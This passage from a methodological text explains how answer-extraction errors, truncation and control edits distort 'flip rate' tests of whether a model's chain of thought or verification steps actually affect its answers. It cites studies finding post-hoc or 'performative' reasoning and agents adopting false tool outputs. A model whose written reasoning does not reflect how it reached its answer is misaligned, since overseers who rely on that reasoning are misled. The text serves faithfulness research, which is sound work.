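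The false benefit appeared because the denominator included replies with no answer. Suppose that 10 of 20 replies recommend walking, 1 recommends driving and the limit cuts off the other 9. The error rate is 50 per cent of all replies but 91 per cent of those with an answer. Leaving out the missing replies would have come closer to the truth here, but it isn't a safe rule, because a short limit may remove the replies that are most likely to be right. Nine of the ten correct answers in Jo's final data came from thinking mode, after long deliberation.

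The same problem can distort a test that uses free continuation. When the trace is cut early, the model has more reasoning left to write, so it hits a fixed length limit before answering more often than when the trace is cut late. If missing answers count as flips, the early part of the trace will look more important than it is.

A limit that shrinks with the remaining text can have the opposite effect. Wang and Zhu mention a cap of twice the length that remained in the original trace. For the larger Qwen3 model with thinking on, the share of correct continuations on MATH-500 fell from 81 per cent at the halfway cut to 67.5 per cent at the 90 per cent cut. They suggest that the later reasoning disturbs an answer the model already had. However, the last tenth of an average trace is about 290 tokens, so the cap would be about 580, and a model that started another check could easily reach it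 before answering. Truncation can't be the only factor, because on GPQA-Diamond the share of correct continuations rose towards the end. Counting the truncated continuations at each cut would show how much of the fall truncation explains.

*Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (Manik and Wang, 2026) reports an extreme case of missing answers. Manik and Wang ran seven open-weight models through one pipeline, with a limit of 512 tokens on GSM8K. For Phi-4-Reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model, the extractor found no answer on 95.8 to 98.3 per cent of the problems, depending on the prompt. Manik and Wang attribute this to the model's failure to produce a final answer in the expected form. The token limit is another plausible cause, since nearly all the outputs contained a thinking trace and such traces often run to thousands of tokens.

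### Failure rates by model and task

How often an extractor finds no answer depends heavily on the model and the task. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured this for 36 open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters on 15 tasks. They asked each model to end its reply with "Final answer:" followed by the answer, allowed 2,048 tokens, and searched for that phrase with a regular expression (a text-matching pattern). The table shows the percentage of outputs in which the search found no answer for some of these models and tasks. MATH is the collection of competition problems from which MATH-500 is drawn.

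| Model | MMLU | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 9.0 | 36.4 | 28.1 | 84.9 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.6 | 25.2 | 1.2 | 18.5 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.9 | 7.4 | 25.4 | 92.1 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 34.5 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.1 | 7.8 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 50.0 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 1.6 | 51.1 | 1.3 | 15.8 | 80.0 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 16.7 |

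Larger models usually follow the format better, but Llama 3 70B failed to follow it on 92.1 per cent of MATH problems, five times as often as the 8-billion-parameter version. Comparing the two models' flip rates on MATH would therefore mostly measure differences in how they write their last line.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also had a large judge model mark every reply, and comparing its marks with the pattern's shows why the outputs could not be parsed. On MATH, the unparsed outputs lowered Llama 3 70B's accuracy by 71.5 points. About 78 per cent of them must therefore have contained the right answer in another form, which a better extractor could recover. On the 30 AIME problems, 16 of Llama 3 8B's outputs were unparsed, but this did not lower its accuracy, so none of the 16 contained a correct answer. A likely reason is that they were truncated, which no extractor can fix.

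A pattern that rarely fails to find an answer can still misread the answers it finds. For Qwen3 32B on MMLU, the pattern found an answer in 99.9 per cent of outputs but understated accuracy by 27.9 points. The pattern captures everything after "Final answer:" and then requires an exact match, so extra words can make a correct answer count as wrong. In the pen problem, "B" and "B) 28 pens" would count as different answers, so a flip test would record a change.

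### What fallback rules do to a flip rate

Many extractors try several rules in order, so that they nearly always return something. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, report how often each of their rules supplied the answer on MMLU-Pro. They tested 13 open-weight models, asked them to repeat the chosen option in full, and used sentence vectors to match the extracted text to the nearest option. These are some of the results, in per cent of outputs:

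| Model | "answer is" | "Answer:" | Text of an option | Last sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 72.8 | 1.9 | 8.2 | 17.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83.8 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 9.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 91.8 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 98.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 99.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

This extractor's final failure rate, the share of cases in which it returned nothing, was at most 0.01 per cent for every model. But for the first DeepSeek model, one answer in six is just the option that most resembles the last sentence. Nowak and colleagues found that most of the DeepSeek failures came from formatting, such as missing spaces.

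A fallback raises or lowers the measured flip rate depending on whether it applies to one answer of a pair or to both. The last-number rule creates a false flip when it misreads only one of the two replies, as it did with "28 of the 36 pens". Truncated outputs are especially prone to this, because their last number is whatever the model was calculating when the tokens ran out. The rule hides a real flip when it extracts the same wrong number from both replies. If the reply ends in "Maya has 28 pens after giving away 8" before the edit and "Maya has 29 pens after giving away 8" after it, the rule records 8 both times.

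The usual MMLU-Pro extractor, as Nowak and colleagues describe it, falls back on the last capital letter from A to J that stands alone. This can be the pronoun "I", so the rule would record option I from "It must be C, I think". If only one of the two replies ends this way, the rule produces a false flip, and if both do, it can't detect any change. If a trace is truncated while the model is working through the options, the last letter is only the option it was considering at the cutoff.

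When that rule also fails, the MMLU-Pro extractor picks an option at random. With k options, a random pick produces a flip with probability 1 − 1/k, which is 90 per cent for ten options. If no answers really changed, but 5 per cent of pairs contained at least one random pick from ten options, the recorded flip rate would be 4.5 per cent. Random picks raise most flip rates, but they lower any rate above 1 − 1/k. If the program restarts its random number generator from the same seed for each question, it picks the same option before and after the cut, so a pair of missing answers is recorded as an unchanged answer.

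### Rule-based extractors and judge models

A judge model's mistakes are harder to spot than a rule's. *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026) shows this in an unrelated field, extracting facts from test documents. When the rule-based extractor failed, it returned nothing, whereas the language models' errors included plausible values. A rule that falls back on the last number in a response loses this advantage, because it returns plausible values too.

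Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared several methods on the same outputs. The table shows the percentage of outputs on which each method's verdict of right or wrong agreed with the reference labels. The labels came from the large judge model, which matched human annotators on 97.5 per cent of 3,212 examples.

| Method | MMLU | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expression | 88.1 | 68.0 | 94.4 | 73.3 |
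| Qwen3 0.6B as judge | 50.2 | 65.9 | 71.2 | 58.7 |
| JudgeLM 33B | 66.6 | 73.5 | 44.3 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3 14B as judge | 98.6 | 95.3 | 99.0 | 93.6 |
| Trained classifier (210 million parameters) | 98.5 | 93.5 | 98.8 | 93.7 |

The best judges were far more accurate than the pattern, but the choice of judge matters. The smallest Qwen3 model did worse than the pattern on all four tasks, and JudgeLM, which was built for evaluation, did worse on every task except GPQA. Letting the judges reason before their verdict did not help. The figure of 68.0 per cent on GPQA is about what a method would score by marking every answer wrong, because the models answered only about 32 per cent of those questions correctly.

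Calling a judge only when the pattern finds nothing requires fewer calls, but it misses most of the errors. On multiple-choice tasks, this raised agreement from 88.8 to 90.5 per cent, while the trained classifier alone reached 97.7. In most of the remaining cases, the pattern had returned a wrong reading instead of finding nothing, so the program did not call the judge.

In a flip test, a judge that receives the question could also solve it and report its own answer. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that withholding the question from their classifier lowered agreement only from 97.7 to 97.3 per cent on multiple choice and left it at 93.9 per cent on mathematics. An experimenter can probably withhold the question on such tasks with little loss of accuracy. But these figures come from marking answers right or wrong, and a flip test must also detect a change from one wrong answer to another,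 which such marking can't show.

An extractor's accuracy can differ greatly from what its developer expects, as Jo's figures show. A rule-based scorer disagreed with human labels on 20 of 32 new cases, mostly because it missed recommendations the model had made. Jo replaced it with Qwen3-8B as a judge, which agreed with human labels on 62 of 64 test cases and on all 20 real replies Jo checked by hand. After the same audit, Jo also dropped a second measure, whether the answer came before the reasoning, because agreement on it was only 82.8 per cent.

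Small audits leave a lot of uncertainty. Agreement on 62 out of 64 replies is compatible with a misreading rate of about 1 to 11 per cent. A judge that misread 14 per cent of replies would still get 20 out of 20 right about 5 per cent of the time. Running the judge repeatedly on the same reply doesn't solve this. Qian and He (2026) point out in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* that taking more samples from a verifier gives a better estimate of its average verdict but can't remove its bias.

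*EuroLLM-22B* (2026) justifies its use of a judge by comparing how well each method correlates with 1,200 human annotations. A correlation helps an experimenter choose between extractors, but correcting a flip rate requires the misreading rates themselves, measured separately before and after the intervention.

### How misreadings add up

Comparing two answers gives the extractor two chances to make a mistake. Suppose that each question has two options and that a misreading always records the other option. Write

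p = the share of pairs in which the answer really changed

a = the chance that the extractor misreads the answer before the intervention

b = the chance that it misreads the answer after the intervention

If the misreadings are independent of each other and of whether the answer changed, the chance of exactly one misreading in a pair is

e = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

One misreading turns a match into a flip, or a flip into a match. Two misreadings cancel out, because both recorded answers switch to the other option. The observed flip rate is therefore

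observed rate = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

The first term is the rate of real flips that the extractor preserves, and the second is the rate of false ones. With p, a and b all at 5 per cent, e is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, and the observed rate is 0.05 × 0.905 + 0.95 × 0.095 = 0.1355, or 13.55 per cent. In 1,000 pairs, the extractor would record about 45 of the 50 real flips. It would also record about 90 false flips among the 950 unchanged pairs, so two thirds of the recorded flips would be false even though the extractor is right 95 per cent of the time.

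In the table, the true flip rate stays at 5 per cent while the misreading rate varies. Each misreading rate applies both before and after the intervention.

| Misreading rate (%) | Observed flip rate (%) | Share of recorded flips that are false (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 | 28 |
| 2.5 | 9.4 | 49 |
| 5 | 13.6 | 67 |
| 12 | 24.0 | 84 |

Two models that rely on their reasoning equally can therefore have very different scores. If the extractor misreads 1 per cent of one model's answers and 5 per cent of the other's, the second model's observed flip rate can be twice as high.

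An experimenter who knows the misreading rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

p = (observed rate − e) / (1 − 2e)

For the example, this gives (0.1355 − 0.095) / 0.81 = 0.05, the correct flip rate. But the result is very sensitive to the assumed misreading rate. Assuming 3 per cent would give a corrected flip rate of 8.7 per cent, and assuming 7 per cent would give 0.7 per cent. An audit of 64 cases can't distinguish between these misreading rates. Improving the extractor is usually a better use of time than correcting its results.

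With more than two options, or with numerical answers, two misreadings usually don't cancel. If misreadings never produce a match by accident, a pair matches only when the answer stayed the same and the extractor read it correctly both times. The observed flip rate is then 1 − (1 − p)(1 − a)(1 − b), which is 14.3 per cent when p, a and b are each 5 per cent.

### Errors that both readings share

The formula assumes independent misreadings, but an extractor often makes the same mistake before and after the intervention. The effect on the flip rate depends on the kind of mistake. If the extractor swaps the two options in both readings, the comparison is still correct, because a change from yes to no is read as a change from no to yes, which still counts as a flip.

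A shared mistake hides flips when it gives different answers the same recorded value. The last-number rule did this when it recorded 8 for both 28 and 29. Sign-blind extraction does it to 50 and −50, and a rule that records only the name of a tool does it to payments of different sizes. If such a mistake affects a share s of pairs, regardless of whether the answer changed, and the extractor reads the others correctly, then

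observed rate = p(1 − s)

If the true flip rate is 5 per cent and a mistake hides any flip in 40 per cent of pairs, the observed rate is 3 per cent. The error rate is the same before and after the intervention, so comparing the two would not reveal the mistake. The missing flips are among the apparent matches, so an audit has to sample those as well as the recorded flips.

### Counting the unparsed pairs

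The experimenter still has to decide what to do with pairs in which at least one output has no readable answer. Take 200 pairs, of which 20 have changed answers, 160 have unchanged answers and 20 are unparsed. There are three common ways to calculate the flip rate:

| Treatment of the 20 unparsed pairs | Calculation | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as unchanged | 20 / 200 | 10.0 |
| Leave them out | 20 / 180 | 11.1 |
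| Count them as changed | 40 / 200 | 20.0 |

If the other 180 readings are correct, the true rate for all 200 pairs lies between 10 and 20 per cent. Leaving out the unparsed pairs gives a figure near the bottom of that range, which is accurate only if answers changed as often in those pairs as in the rest. That is doubtful when a token limit caused the missing outputs, because long outputs tend to come from harder questions, where answers are probably less stable.

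An experimenter can make this choice in code without noticing. Many programs record a missing answer as an empty value and treat two empty values as equal. They then count a pair with two missing answers as unchanged and a pair with one missing answer as a flip.

With 20 unparsed pairs, it is best to read them. If 8 turn out to contain changed answers and 12 unchanged ones, the rate is 28 out of 200, or 14 per cent. Outputs that the token limit cut off need to be rerun with a higher limit. Replies in which the model really declines to answer, like the four that Jo found, are best counted as a separate outcome. A model that answers when given its full reasoning but declines without it has changed its behaviour, even though there is no second answer to compare.

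Reading the outputs by hand does not help when nearly all of them lack an answer. Suppose an experimenter ran a flip test on Phi-4-Reasoning and found no answer in 95.8 per cent of outputs both before and after the intervention. Both answers would then be missing in at least 91.6 per cent of pairs. A program that treats empty values as equal would report a flip rate of at most 8.4 per cent, and the reasoning would look almost entirely post hoc. A program that counts every unparsed pair as changed would report a rate of at least 95.8 per cent from the same outputs. Excluding those pairs would leave at most 10 of the 238 problems in Manik and Wang's set.

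## A worked test of whether a verification step changes the answer

Suppose an agent, a model that can call tools, works out that Maya has 28 pens left. It then runs code to test whether 28 + 8 equals 3 × 12. The code returns "True", the agent writes "The check passed", and it answers 28. Did the check affect the answer?

One test is to delete the check and ask for the answer again. If the model still answers 28, it didn't need the check to give that answer, but it may still have taken the check into account. A passing check gives no reason to change an answer, and the model might have corrected itself if the code had returned "False". A changed answer is also hard to interpret until the experimenter knows how often deleting some other passage would have changed it.

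### Stopping a model before it reflects

Most of the published evidence comes from mathematics problems, where models often reach an answer and then recheck it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. They used a language model to mark every line that stated a candidate answer, and human readers judged 94 per cent of 426 extractions correct. They counted the text between two successive candidates as a reflection. More than 90 per cent of reflections only confirmed the earlier answer, and for most models fewer than 2 per cent turned a wrong answer into a right one.

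A different extractor could miss those corrections. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) uses a rule that finds the earliest passage containing the model's final answer. If the model first proposes 36 and then corrects it to 28 during a check, this rule finds only the 28.

Kang and colleagues also cut traces at a candidate answer, inserted the tag that closes the reasoning, and let the model write its reply. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of the replies gave a different answer from the candidate. However, they had kept only traces that ended with the correct answer and stated it more than six times, which favours problems where the model had little to correct. When they stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer on ordinary benchmark problems, average accuracy fell from 84.7 to 80.9 per cent.

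That loss of 3.8 points is slightly more than reflection seemed to add in any of the eight models, where final answers beat first candidates by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Some of the loss may come from the small model that decided when to stop, since it could mistake an intermediate value for a candidate answer.

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used free continuation instead in *Self-Verification Dilemma*. GPT-5 labelled 85 to 95 per cent of the rechecks in their traces as only confirming earlier work. When a model began a recheck of a kind that had rarely found errors before, they inserted a short instruction to move on. This cut token use by up to 20.3 per cent with about the same accuracy. But individual answers can change even when accuracy stays the same. The method also leaves in place the rechecks most likely to find a mistake.

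*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports an even more stable result, though without deleting anything. It tracks answer probabilities through 1,704 steps that models wrote after committing to an answer, in 314 traces. The leading answer never changed. The paper argues that real checking would have led to a revision at least occasionally. That is plausible, but real checks would also leave the answer unchanged if the model had already got it right, so a better test would include an error for the check to find.

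### Changing the numbers around a check

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, come close to such a test. They make small random changes to the numbers in one step, cut the trace after it, and add "The final result is". They then measure how much the change affects the probability of the answer that the model gives after its full trace. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered as well. A step's score is the average size of the two effects:

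score = ½ × (|effect with intact earlier steps| + |effect with altered earlier steps|)

In an invented example based on the pen problem, when the earlier steps are intact, the probability of 28 is 0.97 with the original check and 0.96 with an altered one. When the earlier steps are altered, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.20. The score is the average of the two differences, ½ × (0.01 + 0.40) = 0.205. An experimenter who tested the check only in the intact trace would see almost no effect, even though the check can help the model recover the right answer when the earlier steps are wrong.

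Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. By this standard, nearly 60 per cent of Qwen3.6-35B's steps on competition mathematics problems are decorative, as are about 35 per cent of Kimi-K2.6's, including some steps that verify earlier work. A high score is harder to interpret, because the check "28 + 8 = 36" contains the answer, 28. A model that reads the check after faulty steps can copy 28 without verifying anything, much as it would copy a final answer line.

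### When code does the checking

The agent in the example gets its check result from code, and models treat code output differently from other text. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 14 models run code on 300 arithmetic problems and replaced the output with a false number. On average, the models gave the false number as their final answer in 35.5 per cent of runs, and in 33.5 per cent of runs on problems they could solve without the tool.

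In a comparison of six models, the rate was 40.2 per cent when the false output came from the tool and 1.8 per cent when it came from the user. The two conditions also differed in whether the model had access to the tool, so the source label alone may not explain the gap. Still, moving a check's result into a new user turn could easily change its influence.

Yang and colleagues extracted the answer from a line marked "FINAL ANSWER" or, if there was none, used the last number in the output. They found no answer in 237 outputs and counted these as not following the tool. Those outputs are less than 1 per cent of the 25,200 runs with altered code output, so they can't have shifted the overall rate by much.

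Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, found the opposite failure in models trained to use code for mathematics. In one example, the model's reasoning gave 18 and its code gave the correct answer, 17, but the model answered 18. A language model that labelled the traces put at least 15 per cent of the errors in this category for every combination of model and dataset they examined. In these cases the code contradicts the reasoning, whereas a passed check agrees with it, but they still show that an experimenter can't assume that a model uses the result of its own code.

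A check may also affect when the model stops. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) suggests that when code runs without an error, the model can stop reasoning too early, on a wrong answer. Forcing an answer can't reveal this effect because the experimenter decides where the reasoning ends.

For some agents, the experimenter can avoid parsing a written answer. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) has the model pass its intermediate result to a tool that carries out the last step, then compares the tool call's argument before and after an edit. This works provided that the argument determines the outcome.

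### Removing reasoning and replacing it

Deleting a check and replacing it with a failed one are different experiments. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) show how much the results can differ, though they changed the whole reasoning, not just a check. They tested five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on questions with two options. For each model and task, they took 50 replies with a correct answer and made two versions of each. In one, they replaced the reasoning with "... So the best answer is:". In the other, GPT-5 made small edits so that the reasoning implied the wrong option without stating it.

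The table shows the percentage of answers that changed. The first number in each cell is for removal and the second for substitution.

| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 4 / 52 | 2 / 70 | 14 / 62 | 10 / 78 | 6 / 78 |
| Logic | 2 / 40 | 20 / 38 | 0 / 18 | 0 / 30 | 10 / 36 |
| Social norms | 2 / 10 | 0 / 18 | 2 / 12 | 0 / 38 | 0 / 14 |
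| Sports | 10 / 28 | 52 / 54 | 32 / 16 | 16 / 38 | 10 / 42 |

Across the 20 combinations, removal changed 9.6 per cent of answers and substitution changed 38.6 per cent. On the anachronism task, where models judge whether a sentence mixes up historical periods, they rarely needed the reasoning but usually followed it when it was wrong. Someone who ran only the removal test would call this reasoning post hoc, while someone who ran only the substitution test would say the answer depends on it. To explain both results, Cox and colleagues suggest that the model forms an answer in advance but changes it when the written reasoning contradicts it.

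The wording used to remove the reasoning probably also affected the results. Cox and colleagues separately measured accuracy with a prompt that asked for only the answer and gave examples without reasoning. Gemma 2 9B got 77.8 per cent of the sports questions right with this prompt and 89.0 per cent with reasoning. If the dots were equivalent to this prompt, at most 25 per cent of the answers it got right with reasoning could have changed (22.2 divided by 89.0), but 52 per cent did.

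Qwen 2.5 3B shows the opposite discrepancy on the logic task. Its accuracies of 72.4 and 83.2 per cent imply that at least 13 per cent of correct answers should have changed, but none of the 50 did. Cox and colleagues warn that the two procedures differ, because the version with dots keeps the worked examples of reasoning in the prompt. They also sampled at temperature 0.7 and report no rerun with the original reasoning, so some of the changed answers may be noise.

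### An invented test on 200 traces

The following test and all its figures are invented. An experimenter collects 200 traces in which an agent solves a problem, runs a check and writes that it passed. The experimenter makes three copies of each trace:

1. The first copy keeps the check.
2. The second loses the check, including the code, its output and the remark that it passed.
3. The third keeps the check but loses another passage of similar length and form, such as a tool call that lists the files in a folder. This is the control edit.

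All three copies end at the same point, and none contains a terminal answer line, which Garcia's controls would have flagged if present. The experimenter then forces an answer in two ways, always taking the most likely token. Prompt A adds "Therefore, the final answer is" and an opened box inside the reasoning. Prompt B closes the reasoning and starts the reply with "Answer:". One extractor is a judge model that doesn't see the question, and the other takes the last number in the reply.

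The experimenter compares each edited copy with the unedited one, using the same prompt and extractor for both.

| Prompt | Extractor | Flips after deleting the check | Flips after the control edit | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Judge | 36 (18%) | 26 (13%) | 5 |
| A | Last number | 36 (18%) | 26 (13%) | 5 |
| B | Judge | 14 (7%) | 4 (2%) | 5 |
| B | Last number | 30 (15%) | 4 (2%) | 13 |

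With the judge as extractor, a study that used only prompt A would report that deleting the check changes 18 per cent of answers, and one that used only prompt B would report 7 per cent. Most of the flips under prompt A also occur in the control, where the check is still there. Prompt A makes the answer sensitive to almost any edit, perhaps because the model often fills the box with a number it has just read. Under both prompts, deleting the check changes 5 percentage points more answers than the control does, or 10 traces in 200.

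The last row gives a different result because of the extractor. When the check is in the trace, some replies under prompt B mention it, as in "28, because 28 + 8 = 36", and the last-number rule records 36. The rule makes the same mistake on the control copy, so the original and control answers match. When the check is deleted, the model writes only "28", and the change from 36 to 28 counts as a flip. This adds 16 false flips to the deletion count and none to the control count, so subtracting the control count doesn't remove them.

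### Why the traces have to be paired

The totals don't show whether the same traces flipped in both conditions. For prompt A with the judge, the 200 traces might divide like this:

| | Control edit changed the answer | Control edit did not |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the check changed the answer | 24 | 12 |
| Deleting the check did not | 2 | 162 |

The 24 traces in the first cell have unstable answers, so they provide little evidence about the check. The comparison depends on the 12 traces that flipped only after the deletion and the 2 that flipped only after the control edit. If the two edits were equally disruptive, a trace that flipped after only one edit would be equally likely to be in either group, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1.3 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in flip rates is about 1.4 to 8.6 percentage points.

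The same totals could come from 4 traces that flipped both times, 32 that flipped only after the deletion and 22 that flipped only after the control edit. The difference is still 5 points, but a split that uneven would occur by chance about 22 per cent of the time, and the interval now includes zero. Readers can't tell these cases apart if the experimenter reports only 18 and 13 per cent.

Traces also need to be paired across prompts, to see whether an excess of 10 under both prompts comes from the same traces. If the traces are largely the same, that suggests the check has a stable effect. If they hardly overlap, the two differences agree only by coincidence.

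Simple subtraction also fails when the two rates cover different traces. In a web-search test, Yang and colleagues told GPT-5.4-mini to compare search results with its own knowledge. On the 316 questions that both conditions shared, the share of runs that adopted a false search result fell by 3.1 points, from 70.2 to 67.1 per cent. Across all the runs they counted, it fell by 15.9 points, from 72.0 to 56.1 per cent. They counted a run only if the false answer had reached the model, and the 56.1 per cent figure included 85 questions that the 72.0 per cent figure did not. The model adopted the false answer on only 13 of those 85.

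A high control rate causes another problem, because an answer that the disturbance has already changed can't count as a second flip. Write d for the flip rate after the deletion, c for the control rate, and e for the share of otherwise stable answers that deleting the check changes. If the disturbance and the effect of the check are independent, then

d = c + (1 − c)e, so e = (d − c) / (1 − c)

This gives 0.05 / 0.87, or 5.7 per cent, for prompt A and 5.1 per cent for prompt B, so the correction is small. If the rates were 65 and 60 per cent, the difference would still be 5 points, but e would be 12.5 per cent. The formula doesn't apply to questions with two options, because a second change can restore the original answer and two misreadings can cancel out.

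### Letting the agent continue

The experimenter now lets the agent continue from each copy until it answers by itself. Suppose the final answer changes in 6 of the 200 traces after the deletion and in 6 after the control edit, so the deletion no longer changes more answers than the control does. But the agent ran a new check in 130 of the continuations after the deletion. These results can't show that checking is useless, because the agent replaced most of the checks the experimenter had removed.

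Looking only at the 70 continuations without a new check doesn't solve this, because the agent may skip the check on easy problems, where its answer would have been stable anyway. The experimenter could take away the code tool or insert text that discourages checking, as Long and colleagues did. Either measure is a further intervention, so the control copies need it too.

How often a model redoes a check may depend on what else is in its context. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) removed the last 64 tokens of nearly finished reasoning and had the model write 64 new ones. The model finished its reasoning in 21 per cent of cases under ordinary conditions and in 46 per cent when the context included a long additional text. With the long text, it also used fewer words that accompany checking, such as "wait". An agent with a long history of tool calls might therefore redo a deleted check less often than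 the same model would on a short problem.

In the invented test, deleting the check changes the agent's immediate answer in 10 more traces than the control edit does, but it doesn't change the agent's final answer. The result from forcing an immediate answer matters to a developer who plans to stop the agent early. A developer who wants to save tokens by suppressing checks, but otherwise let the agent finish, needs the result from a test where the agent continues freely with new checks suppressed.

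Neither result shows whether the agent would respond to a failed check. To test that, the experimenter can change "True" to "False" and "passed" to "failed", which corresponds to substitution in Cox and colleagues' experiment. But the sensible response to a failed check is to redo the calculation, and an agent that does this correctly will get 28 again, so its final answer won't change even though it responded to the check. The experimenter therefore has to record both the final answer and whether the agent redoes the calculation.

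### Reading the changed outputs

A flip count treats all changed answers alike, whatever happened in the text. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, read a sample of theirs. They controlled how long a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model reasoned, in steps of 500 tokens up to 16,000. If the model tried to finish early, they added "Wait", and when it reached the limit, they closed its reasoning. They then examined 80 randomly chosen cases from AIME problems in which a correct answer had become wrong:

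| What happened in the trace | Cases |
|---|---|
| The model reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it | 54 |
| The model tried another approach and made an error | 16 |
| The output degraded, with no clear reason for the new answer | 10 |

In one of the 54 cases, the model correctly answered 220, then double-checked, concluded that it had overcounted, and changed the answer to 198. The check clearly affected the answer, for the worse. In one of the 10 degraded cases, the model restated the same equations without making progress and ended with a different answer. This doesn't show that a check overturned the answer, but an automatic count would treat both changes the same way.

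With a sample of 80, the true share of degraded outputs could be from about 7 to 21 per cent. It is also unclear which set of flips the sample represents. Zhou and colleagues describe their totals as counting all flips from a given budget up to 16,000 tokens, and such a total can't grow as the starting budget increases. Yet the number of flips from correct to wrong rises from 31 at 1,000 tokens to 83 at 16,000.

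The added "Wait" could have prompted some of the reconsideration. Zhou and colleagues checked for this with 312 traces that ran past 8,000 tokens without it, and found a similar pattern. Among traces longer than 10,000 tokens, harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones by 1.31 to 1 in the natural traces and 1.42 to 1 in the forced ones. None of their categories covers answers that the extractor misread, so the audit doesn't show whether there were any.

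In the invented test, the outputs most worth reading come from the 14 traces under prompt A that flipped in only one condition. If 5 of the 12 deletion flips were unfinished boxes or intermediate values such as 36, 7 would remain, against 2 for the control. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18 per cent of the time, so the evidence for an effect would be much weaker. Whoever reads the outputs shouldn't know which edit produced each one, because it is easy to find reasons to discard an inconvenient flip. The same person should also check a sample of the 162 traces recorded as unchanged in both conditions for hidden flips.
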